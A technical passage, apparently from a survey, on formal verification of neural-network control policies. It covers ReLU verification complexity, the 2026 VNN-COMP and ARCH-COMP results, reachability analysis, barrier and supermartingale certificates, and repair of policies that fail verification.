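A solver can work through such cases exactly. In the example, only h₂ is undecided. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.6. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the margin is 3.25 − 2.25x₁ − 4.25x₂, which is at least 0.15. Linear programming, which optimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, solves each case. But n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the obstacle for earlier solvers.

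In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues postpone most of the splitting with a solver that extends simplex, an algorithm for linear programming. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input and corrects the mismatch during the search. In the example, a search for an unsafe reading could start from x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.2, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.2, which gives the margin of −0.05. But the input to h₂ is 0 at that reading, so its output must be 0, not 0.2. The solver adjusts the values to remove the mismatch, and splits the neuron into two cases only if the adjustments fail. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, and says it can often ignore many of the ReLU constraints, which cause most of the difficulty.

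The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, which made them about ten times larger than the networks that earlier methods could analyse. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The researchers wrote ten properties. A property of this type restricts the advisories that a network may give in a region of encounters, such as those where an intruder is straight ahead and closing. These regions are much wider than a typical sensor error, but the proof works in the same way.

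Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time. Running the network once can confirm an unsafe reading, but a claim of safety usually has no short proof that a second program could check. The competition's rules reflect this by requiring tools to supply an input that causes any violation they report, but not a proof when they report "holds". Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of safety as a long-term goal.

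The theorem describes the worst case over all networks and does not imply that any particular trained policy is hard to verify. Within a small box, many neurons may be always on or always off, as h₁ was, and only the undecided ones need splitting. Relusplitter, one set of problems in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends on how the policy is written as a network as well as on what the policy does.

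Even networks that encode NP-hard problems can be manageable at moderate size. Another benchmark set converts random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, using constructions modelled on those of Katz and colleagues. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles. The hardness theorem still implies that success on these networks does not guarantee success on others, and that faster hardware cannot keep up if the number of cases doubles with every undecided neuron.

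### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The organizers of the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track, using cloud machines of equal cost. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with one network, one property and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, giving no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guessed would therefore have to be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain points on average.

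α,β-CROWN won both years and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. The α refers to the lines that bound each ReLU from below, whose slopes the tool adjusts until the final bound is as tight as possible. The β refers to a technique for including the conditions from each split in the same calculation. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

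The table lists four benchmarks related to control and one image benchmark for comparison. An instance counts as solved if the tool correctly determined whether the property holds.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Best share solved | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 3 |
| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 3 |
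| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 0 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks used to take days and now takes seconds. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and PyRAT, one of the three tools with a perfect result, needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 instances. The properties hold in 139 instances and fail in 47, so about a quarter of the checks on these prototype networks found a real violation of the written requirement.

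Each network in cersyve contains a control policy, the equations of motion and a certificate function, so a verifier for single networks can check conditions that imply safety over many steps. The input box covers the whole bounded state space rather than the neighbourhood of one reading. Six of the 12 certificates passed and six failed.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark shows that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Its network has only 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved that any property holds. The third-best tool solved just 11% of the instances, all of them violations. In contrast, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for an image network with 138 million parameters, where some properties let only a single pixel change. The size of the box and the narrowness of the true margin can matter more than the size of the network. Vibecheck's perfect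 result on LSNC-ReLU is more informative than α,β-CROWN's because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark. In 2025 that team also reported a new technique that discards parts of a box already known to be safe and, by its own account, cuts the running time for this kind of stability proof by more than half.

The competition checks answers more reliably than it checks proofs. SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling, and its developer states that its "holds" verdicts are unsound. It still received full marks on the taxiway benchmark because its verdicts agreed with the other tools'. On a benchmark of image transformers, ACT reported "holds" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may well be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

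Another benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. On its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and another tool, NeuralSAT, received eight, but the results do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. A method can be sound in theory while its implementation has bugs or rounding errors.

Most of the competition's networks are not reinforcement-learning policies. Marzari and colleagues ran verifiers on policies for ACAS Xu, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and flying in formation (Dubin's rejoin). All were fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and the properties concerned sensor noise. The tools performed about equally on ACAS Xu, but on the policy benchmarks, those based on bound propagation were faster than the exact solvers as the number of properties grew. An engineer certifying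 a policy around thousands of different readings needs many proofs, so the time per proof matters more than the ability to settle one very hard instance.

### Finding all unsafe readings

A policy that fails at a single reading gets the same verdict, "violated", as one that fails across half the box. Suppose the weight of 3.25 in the two-neuron example were 5. The network would then drive forward whenever 4x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ 5. Within the box, these readings form a triangle in one corner that covers 1/48 of the area, or about 2.1%. A test of 100 readings drawn uniformly at random from the box would have a 12% chance of missing the triangle.

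A verifier can map such regions with the same bounds, marking pieces as safe or unsafe and splitting the rest further. In the piece with x₁ in [0.99, 1.0] and x₂ in [0.19, 0.2], for example, h₁ is at most 0.81 and h₂ is at least 0.18, so the margin is at most 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 and every reading is unsafe.

Measuring the unsafe region exactly is harder than finding one point in it, because a verifier cannot stop at the first counterexample. Exact measurement is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist.

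Marzari and colleagues compare methods for listing unsafe regions. In the table, coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method found. The survey does not define its error figure, which is probably the share of the listed region that is safe. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
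| VCAS | PREMAP (bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP (bounds) | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, the sampling method was about 21,000 times faster than the exact one, with an error of 0.06%, but it missed 9.5% of the unsafe region. An engineer deciding where to collect more training data can accept that, but it means that not everything outside the list can be treated as safe. The survey gives no exact results for the other tasks. On larger networks, exact methods often run out of memory because they break the unsafe region into so many fragments.

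In an earlier study, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the unsafe share, which they call the Adversarial Rate, for agents that had passed extensive tests. The agents crossed a grid with randomly placed obstacles. Each agent received a noisy reading of its own position, four signals showing whether a neighbouring cell contained an obstacle, and the goal's coordinates. The safety property was that the agent must never move towards a cell where it had just detected an obstacle.

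The researchers selected 25 agents from five training runs and tested each for 500 episodes, or roughly 120,000 moves, without a collision. They then searched for violations with their verifier, ProVe, which uses interval bounds and splitting. The Adversarial Rate was between 0.05 and 0.09 for all five training runs. The results table gives no unit, but percentages are the more cautious reading. Even then, 120,000 inputs spread evenly over the domain would have hit between 60 and 108 violations. The agents' ordinary movements must therefore have kept away from the unsafe regions, and the researchers also conclude that the violations cluster in small parts of the input space. When they sampled near ProVe's counterexamples, the collision rate rose to between 1.1 and 2.1, again without a unit.

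The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and current verifiers can handle much larger ones. The finding about testing does not depend on network size, though, and an attacker would aim for the regions that ordinary episodes avoid. The study also used an approximate counting method, which became unreliable when the unsafe share was around 1% or less, so the researchers had to go back to full verification for nearly safe policies.

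### From one decision to a collision

In the grid, an Adversarial Rate of zero would have ruled out collisions, because the obstacles stood still, each move had one outcome, and the properties covered every unsafe move. Corsi and colleagues could not claim the same for their second task, in which a wheeled robot navigates using 15 laser distance readings and continuous speed commands. They verified a fixed list of properties for that task and did not try to cover every possible collision.

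Small errors can also add up over many steps. Suppose a robot steers by compass along a wall half a metre away, and a verifier has proved that no compass error in the allowed range can put its steering off by more than one degree. An attacker who pushes the compass the same way at every step can still make the robot hit the wall after about 29 metres, without any single decision violating the proved bound. Ruling out this collision requires closed-loop verification.

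Many agents that see only part of their surroundings use recurrent networks, whose actions depend on a hidden state built up from earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that most verifiers treat each decision as if the network had no memory. For a recurrent network, a proof about the current observation would also have to cover every hidden state that a real history could produce. No practical method can describe that set exactly, and an over-approximation may include hidden states that could never occur.

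In a single-decision proof, a moving adversary appears only in the sensor readings. Suppose the verifier has proved that the delivery robot never drives forward when the second robot is within half a metre, whatever the sensor error. Each robot can cover 0.4 metres between decisions. At a distance of one metre the property does not apply, so the delivery robot may drive forward while the second robot approaches, and the gap shrinks to 0.2 metres. The delivery robot then satisfies the property by turning on the spot, but the second robot drives into it. A larger safety distance might have prevented the collision, but the right distance depends on how fast the second robot can move and what the delivery robot can still do over the next few steps.

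## Proofs about whole trajectories under bounded or random disturbances

In the last example, the delivery robot obeyed its verified rule at every step, and the second robot still drove into it. A proof that rules out such a collision needs equations for how the robots move, and it has to cover many decisions made under disturbances. Forward reachability does this by computing every state the system could be in. Certificate functions can prove the same claim without computing any trajectory.

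### Pushing a set of states forward

Let f be the equations of motion, π the policy and W the set of disturbances that can occur in a single step, so that D contains every sequence drawn from W. If Rₜ is the set of possible states at step t, then R₀ is the set X₀ of allowed starting states and

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s), d) : s ∈ Rₜ, d ∈ W }

At each step, the verifier bounds the policy's outputs over the states in Rₜ, usually with the bound propagation used for single decisions. It then applies the equations of motion to the states, actions and disturbances and checks that the resulting set does not intersect the unsafe set U. Because a robot also moves between decisions, continuous-time tools enclose its whole path from one control update to the next.

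A computer can rarely store the exact sets, so the verifier replaces each one with a simpler, larger set. The next step starts from that larger set, so the error can compound.

Take a cart that should stay near the middle of a track. Its position x is its distance from the centre in metres, the policy moves it by u = −0.2x, and a disturbance d pushes it by up to 0.1 metres in either direction at every step:

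x′ = x + u + d

The cart starts within 0.1 metres of the centre. Substituting the policy gives x′ = 0.8x + d, so the largest possible distance r follows

r′ = 0.8r + 0.1

It grows from 0.1 to 0.18, then to 0.244, and reaches about 0.46 after ten steps. It never exceeds 0.5.

Now suppose the verifier stores only a range for each quantity. It knows that x lies within ±0.1 and u within ±0.02, but it has lost the fact that the policy always pushes the cart back towards the centre. It therefore has to allow for x = 0.1 and u = 0.02 together, and the bound becomes

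r′ = r + 0.2r + 0.1 = 1.2r + 0.1

This gives about 3.2 after ten steps and 22.5 after twenty. If the track ends one metre from the centre, the verifier raises a false alarm at step six, even though the cart can never get more than half a metre from the centre.

Boxes cause a related error, called the wrapping effect, when the motion mixes several variables. If a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but a verifier that draws a new box after every turn ends up with one 16 times as wide.

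### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A zonotope is a set that keeps track of how variables depend on each other. It writes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. For the cart, x = 0.1e₁, so u = −0.02e₁, and the disturbance brings in a new unknown e₂:

x′ = 0.1e₁ − 0.02e₁ + 0.1e₂ = 0.08e₁ + 0.1e₂

The radius is 0.18, which is exact. Zonotopes also turn with a rotation, so linear motion causes no wrapping error. But every step adds unknowns, and a tool eventually has to merge some of them, which makes the set larger again.

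A verifier can enclose a nonlinear neural policy between two linear bounds. Suppose it proves that the network's output stays within 0.01 of −0.2x. The recursion becomes r′ = 0.8r + 0.11, and the bound after ten steps is 0.50 instead of 0.46. The approximation error stays small here because the policy damps it along with the disturbance.

Many tools use Taylor models for nonlinear dynamics. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. For a pendulum within 0.1 radians of upright, a tool can replace sin θ with θ with an error of at most 0.00017. Within 1 radian the error can reach 0.16, so the method works best on small sets. Higher-order polynomials are more accurate, but the number of terms grows combinatorially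 with the number of state variables.

Splitting only the starting set into smaller pieces would hardly help the verifier that stores ranges. Even from a single starting point, its bound for the cart is 2.6 after ten steps, because it inflates each new disturbance in the same way. Splitting again at every step, into pieces 0.02 metres wide, would reduce the bound to 0.47, but it would take almost 50 pieces for one variable and about five million for four variables of the same kind.

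### Safety without a time limit

Algorithms can answer any question about a single decision by a ReLU network, but not every question about how the system it controls behaves over unlimited time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system reaches a given set of states, even when the environment is trivial and the network has a fixed depth and only three inputs and outputs. This is because a network in a feedback loop can simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer that can run any program. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any program ever halts, which is impossible.

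The environment alone can cause the same difficulty. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the problem is undecidable for non-linear equations of motion, such as those of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, regardless of the controller. The paper therefore uses a sound over-approximation.

We can still prove that a particular system is safe forever, even though the general problem is undecidable. If the cart is within 0.5 metres of the centre, then after one more step it is within 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 metres. The range maps into itself, so the cart can never leave it. A reachability tool can look for the same pattern. Once a newly computed set lies inside the previous one, all later sets lie inside that previous set too.

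### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks for the category on neural-network controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the motion.

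The table shows seven of the tasks. A time means that the tool proved the property.

| Task | State variables | Origin of the policy | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | model predictive control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | imitates another controller | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | imitates another controller | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
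| Quadrotor | 12 | not reported | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | reinforcement learning | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | reinforcement learning on sets | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | reinforcement learning | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

Sasaki and colleagues describe the controllers in only two of the 12 benchmarks, navigation and docking, as trained by reinforcement learning. Several of the other networks were trained to imitate a conventional controller. In principle, reachability analysis works the same way however the weights were obtained, but a network that imitates a smooth controller may be easier to enclose than a policy trained to maximize reward. The competition does not test this, because it never runs both kinds of policy on the same task.

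The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

Nobody solved the original docking task, in which the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit being non-linear. That may not be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set of states grew very large over time even though its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

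Other proofs also cover only part of the intended starting set. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor from a starting box 100 times narrower than intended in each of six variables, which has a trillionth of the volume. Balancing a pole on a cart requires 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved that the pole settles, but only from a starting set with 40% of the intended width in each of four variables, or under 3% of the volume.

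Some proofs failed because the system actually violated the property being checked. All three tools in the table found such violations in a 12-variable airplane model and in one of two double-pendulum controllers. That controller is labelled "more robust" in the benchmark, although it faced tighter limits than the other one.

The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.12 seconds on cruise control, but it assumes that the policy updates continuously instead of, say, ten times a second. That assumption reverses one result, because the single pendulum meets its specification when the policy updates every 0.05 seconds but violates it when the same network updates continuously. On attitude control, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but its text describes a proof.

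Progress has been slow since 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) covered five tools on 12 benchmarks and reported speed-ups of up to ten times. One of them, GoTube, gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also covered five tools, with immrax in place of GoTube. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks and hardware, and the returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, for example cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

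### Which disturbances the benchmarks contain

Most of the uncertainty in these tasks is about where the system starts. Once it is moving, very little disturbs it.

The unicycle is the only benchmark with an explicit disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the car's acceleration. The largest such error would shift the car by 0.005 units if left uncorrected for the full ten seconds, while the target region is 1.2 units long and 0.4 wide. JuliaReach also treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes over time.

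In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and about 2 metres per second faster, and its brake command is always a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Emergency braking can be about four times as strong. The proof covers a range of gaps and speeds but only this one braking command.

VerticalCAS is a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The intruder keeps a constant horizontal course 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it at one of four rates. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

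The specification requires this for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice, but no tool proved it. The tools checked at most two fixed pilot strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest.

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
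| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

Even the first row does not prove the result for all pilots. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may not be the worst over ten seconds, because a different altitude can trigger different advice. The violations are also milder than they sound, because each run starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In a violation, they come within 100 feet vertically while still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

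None of these opponents reacts to the agent. Allowing an intruder to manoeuvre freely turns the problem into a game.

### Certificate functions

The argument that the cart never leaves its half-metre range did not need a list of reachable sets. A barrier function generalizes it. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every s ∈ X₀
- B(s) > 0 for every s ∈ U
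- B(f(s, π(s), d)) ≤ 0 for every s with B(s) ≤ 0 and every d ∈ W

The system starts in the region where the barrier function B is zero or negative. No disturbance can take it out of that region in a single step, and the region contains no unsafe states, so the system is safe for all time. This holds for every sequence of disturbances, including one chosen by an attacker who can see the state.

For the cart, suppose U contains every position more than 0.6 metres from the centre. The function B(x) = |x| − 0.5 satisfies all three conditions. If the disturbance can reach 0.12 metres, B(x) = |x| − 0.6 works instead, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.6. At 0.13 metres no barrier function exists, because a steady push of that size carries the cart past 0.6 metres, towards 0.65.

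The same calculation handles sensor errors. If the policy's reading of x is off by up to 0.1 metres, its action changes by up to 0.02 metres. Adding this to a physical push of 0.1 metres gives a total disturbance of up to 0.12 metres, so the cart is only just safe.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Under a persistent disturbance, V cannot fall to zero. For the cart, V(x) = |x| falls whenever the cart is more than 0.5 metres from the goal. This proves only that, from any starting point, the cart approaches the region within 0.5 metres of the goal.

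### Random disturbances

When disturbances are random, V only has to fall on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose V is never negative and satisfies

E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s)

at every state s that the system can pass through before the run ends. Suppose also that V is at most 0.02 on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe states. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%.

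A gambling analogy explains the bound. A player starts with 2 cents in a game that is never in their favour, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching one dollar. The player's average final wealth is therefore at most 2 cents. Each 1% chance of finishing with a dollar adds 1 cent to that average, so the chance of reaching a dollar is at most 2%, and the chance of not reaching it is at least 98%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind, with a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 98% when β = 50.

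A safety condition that must hold for all time is sometimes impossible to meet. If the disturbance on the cart follows a bell curve, pushes of any size are possible, so every step carries a small chance of throwing the cart off the track. Over unlimited time this will happen with probability 1, so no function V can prove that the cart stays on. One solution is to end the run at a goal, so that the system only has to stay safe until it arrives. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates of this form, called reach-avoid supermartingales, for systems that move in discrete steps. Another solution is to limit the run to T steps. If V can rise by at most c per step on average, the bound becomes 0.02 + cT.

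The 2% bound also depends on the probabilities in the model. It no longer applies if an attacker chooses the worst possible disturbance at every step. A barrier function's guarantee still holds against that attacker as long as the disturbances stay within W.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

For most systems nobody can write down B or V by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to represent the function. Training alone doesn't prove that the required conditions hold at every state, because it uses only sampled states. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes the usual remedy, in which a solver for logical formulas checks the candidate function and returns any state it finds where a condition fails. Training then continues with that state included, and the loop repeats until the solver finds no failures.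 A variant called Neural Lyapunov Control trains the policy and its certificate together.

Bound propagation can also check certificates, as in the cersyve problems of the 2026 competition for single-decision proofs. The certificate conditions involve only one step, so a claim about all future time becomes a property of a single network. The drone stability proofs in the same competition follow the line of work in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). "Output feedback" means that the policy sees only some measurements, not the full state. Both sets of problems have at most six inputs.

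Six variables is few compared with the 12 that reachability tools handled for the quadrotor. A reachability tool only needs to cover the states the system visits within a few seconds, often from a small starting set, whereas a certificate has to satisfy its conditions throughout a region that the system never leaves. If the checker uses a grid with 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion.

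For random disturbances, the checker also needs a bound on the expected value after the next step. Žikelić and colleagues compute this bound for systems whose behaviour cannot change faster than a known rate, which lets them draw conclusions about the space between checked points. They tested it on three reinforcement-learning tasks. The method can train a policy from scratch, verify an existing one, or adjust one that fails. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to continuous-time systems, uses interval bound propagation as the checker, and demonstrates the approach on a pendulum controlled by a neural policy under random forces.

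*Training with Hard Constraints* gives a practical reason to train the policy and its certificate together. Deep policies often cannot achieve a high probability of success, so an engineer who trains first and certifies afterwards has to retrain repeatedly, and the failed proofs don't show how to change the policy.

### Attacks on camera images

The policies discussed so far receive a few measured quantities, but a driving agent may receive an image with thousands of pixels. Safety still depends on the cars' actual positions, so *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) splits the policy into two networks. One estimates the positions of other cars from the image, and the other chooses an action from those estimates. The attacker can change every pixel by up to ε at every step.

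Their algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest ε at which no attack can cause an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. At each image it works out which actions the attacker could induce:

1. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds the positions that the first network could report for any allowed change to the image.
2. The verifier then bounds the value that the second network gives to each action over those positions.
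3. Any action that might come out on top stays on the list.

TASC simulates each action on the list, renders the next image, and repeats the procedure from there, building a tree of possible futures. If the tree contains no unsafe state, the agent is safe for that ε, and TASC tries a larger one.

The method works because the list usually holds very few actions. An agent with five actions has about 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences. In the experiments, TASC explored less than 0.01% of the full tree at ten steps and less than 0.001% at fifteen. A more powerful attacker could induce more actions at each image, which would make the tree grow much faster.

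The experiments used three tasks in a driving simulator: a one-way motorway, a road with oncoming traffic, and a motorway exit. Agents with ordinary training received no meaningful certificate. Neither did agents with standard adversarial training, which optimizes the policy against the attacks that one particular search finds. The training methods that did lead to certificates used proven bounds on the networks' outputs instead. A hybrid that applies these bounds to both the whole policy and the position estimates best balanced ordinary reward and certified safety across the three tasks.

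TASC needs only a simulator, not equations of motion. But each proof starts from one known state, and the simulated world has no randomness; in the motorway task, the other cars drive at constant speed. The simulator must also produce the correct image for every future it simulates. If a real camera shows the same scene slightly differently, the attacker's changes start from an image that the proof does not cover.

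### Training and repairing policies so that a proof succeeds

Policies that get the same reward can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, ARCH-COMP's navigation task has two policies of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of states instead of single states, to account for uncertainty about the state. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained policy, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained policy.

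Shen and Chou make the reachable set part of the training. Their tool, DiffReach, is differentiable, so it computes how the size of the set would change if any weight in the network changed slightly. Training then reduces the tracking errors and the size of the set together. In the cart example, this would strengthen the policy's correction. Changing it from u = −0.2x to u = −0.5x keeps the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre instead of 0.5.

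To make this fast enough on graphics processors, Shen and Chou restrict the Taylor models to nearly linear ones with a fixed number of terms. They report tests with up to 72 state variables and experiments on real hardware, including one in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. In some tasks, the equations of motion are a neural network trained on data. The computed sets then enclose everything the learned model can do, but the real block can still leave them if the model is wrong.

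An engineer can also start from a policy that failed verification. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision-tree policies, which choose an action by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold. These thresholds cut a box exactly into smaller boxes, whereas a cut through a zonotope leaves a shape that the tool has to over-approximate. When the verifier finds a box of states that violates the property, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes from there.

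On a task where a car must swing its way out of a valley, none of the 12 original policies passed. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. The same loop without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs. Repeated training and verification therefore account for most of the improvement, and the counterexamples for a smaller part.

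On the harder task of balancing a pole, VESPA raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423, and no run proved all 200 steps before running out of memory. König and colleagues also found a policy with a near-perfect return that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.012% chance of finding such a failure.

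Retraining can break parts of a policy that were working. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) changes individual actions instead. Its policies are compiled circuits that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, so a repair can change one cell's action and leave the rest unchanged.

It is hard to know which cell to change. A car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Kresse and colleagues call such states the losing set. Their method, ReachECO, runs forward reachability until it finds a violation, then searches for other actions that would have avoided it. If none exists at that step, it goes back one step and searches again. They prove that the procedure always terminates and that any policy it certifies is safe in the model.

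ReachECO repaired all five policies for a cruise-control task and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds per policy and changed 12.6% of the cells when it was given only the definition of a collision and tried only full braking as an alternative action. With the exact losing set supplied in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, conventional neural policies received 200,000 further steps of safety-oriented training, but each still collided at least once in tests.

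The method also certified three policies for spacecraft docking, the task that no tool in the competition could solve. Those policies were designed to be easy to verify, so the results are not directly comparable. In a third task, a policy had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the original report may have been a false alarm.

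Neither VESPA nor ReachECO includes a disturbance in its equations of motion, so their proofs cover every starting state in a set but not gusts or sensor errors. ReachECO's cruise-control task also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, and the losing set depends on this assumption. A car closing in at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 10 metres. If the car ahead can also brake, 10 metres is no longer enough, and some states that ReachECO certified as safe belong to the losing set.

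## Proofs against opponents that choose their moves

The car ahead in the cruise-control proofs and the intruder in VerticalCAS follow fixed rules, but an opponent that chooses its moves can brake or turn at the worst moment for the agent. To verify an agent against such an opponent, an analyst models the encounter as a game and works out who wins from each state.

### The safety game

Write g(s) for the safety margin in state s, such as the distance between two robots. It is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. The agent picks an action a, the opponent replies with a move b, and the equations of motion f give the next state. The value V(s) is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee from s onwards:

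V(s) = min { g(s), max over a of min over b of V(f(s, a, b)) }

Each action is worth what the agent gets under the opponent's worst reply, and the agent takes the action that is worth most. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and the current margin, because a collision now still counts even if every later state is safe. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the agent safe against every allowed opponent; otherwise, the opponent can force a collision. A computer starts from V = g and applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, the result covers the next k steps.

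Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a lane that the second robot uses. The crossing takes 4 seconds, and the delivery robot cannot turn back once it has started. If the second robot follows a script and always drives at 1 metre per second, it covers 4 metres during the crossing, so it must be more than 4 metres from the crossing point when the delivery robot starts. If the second robot may choose any speed up to 2 metres per second, it can cover 8 metres, so it must be more than 8 metres away.

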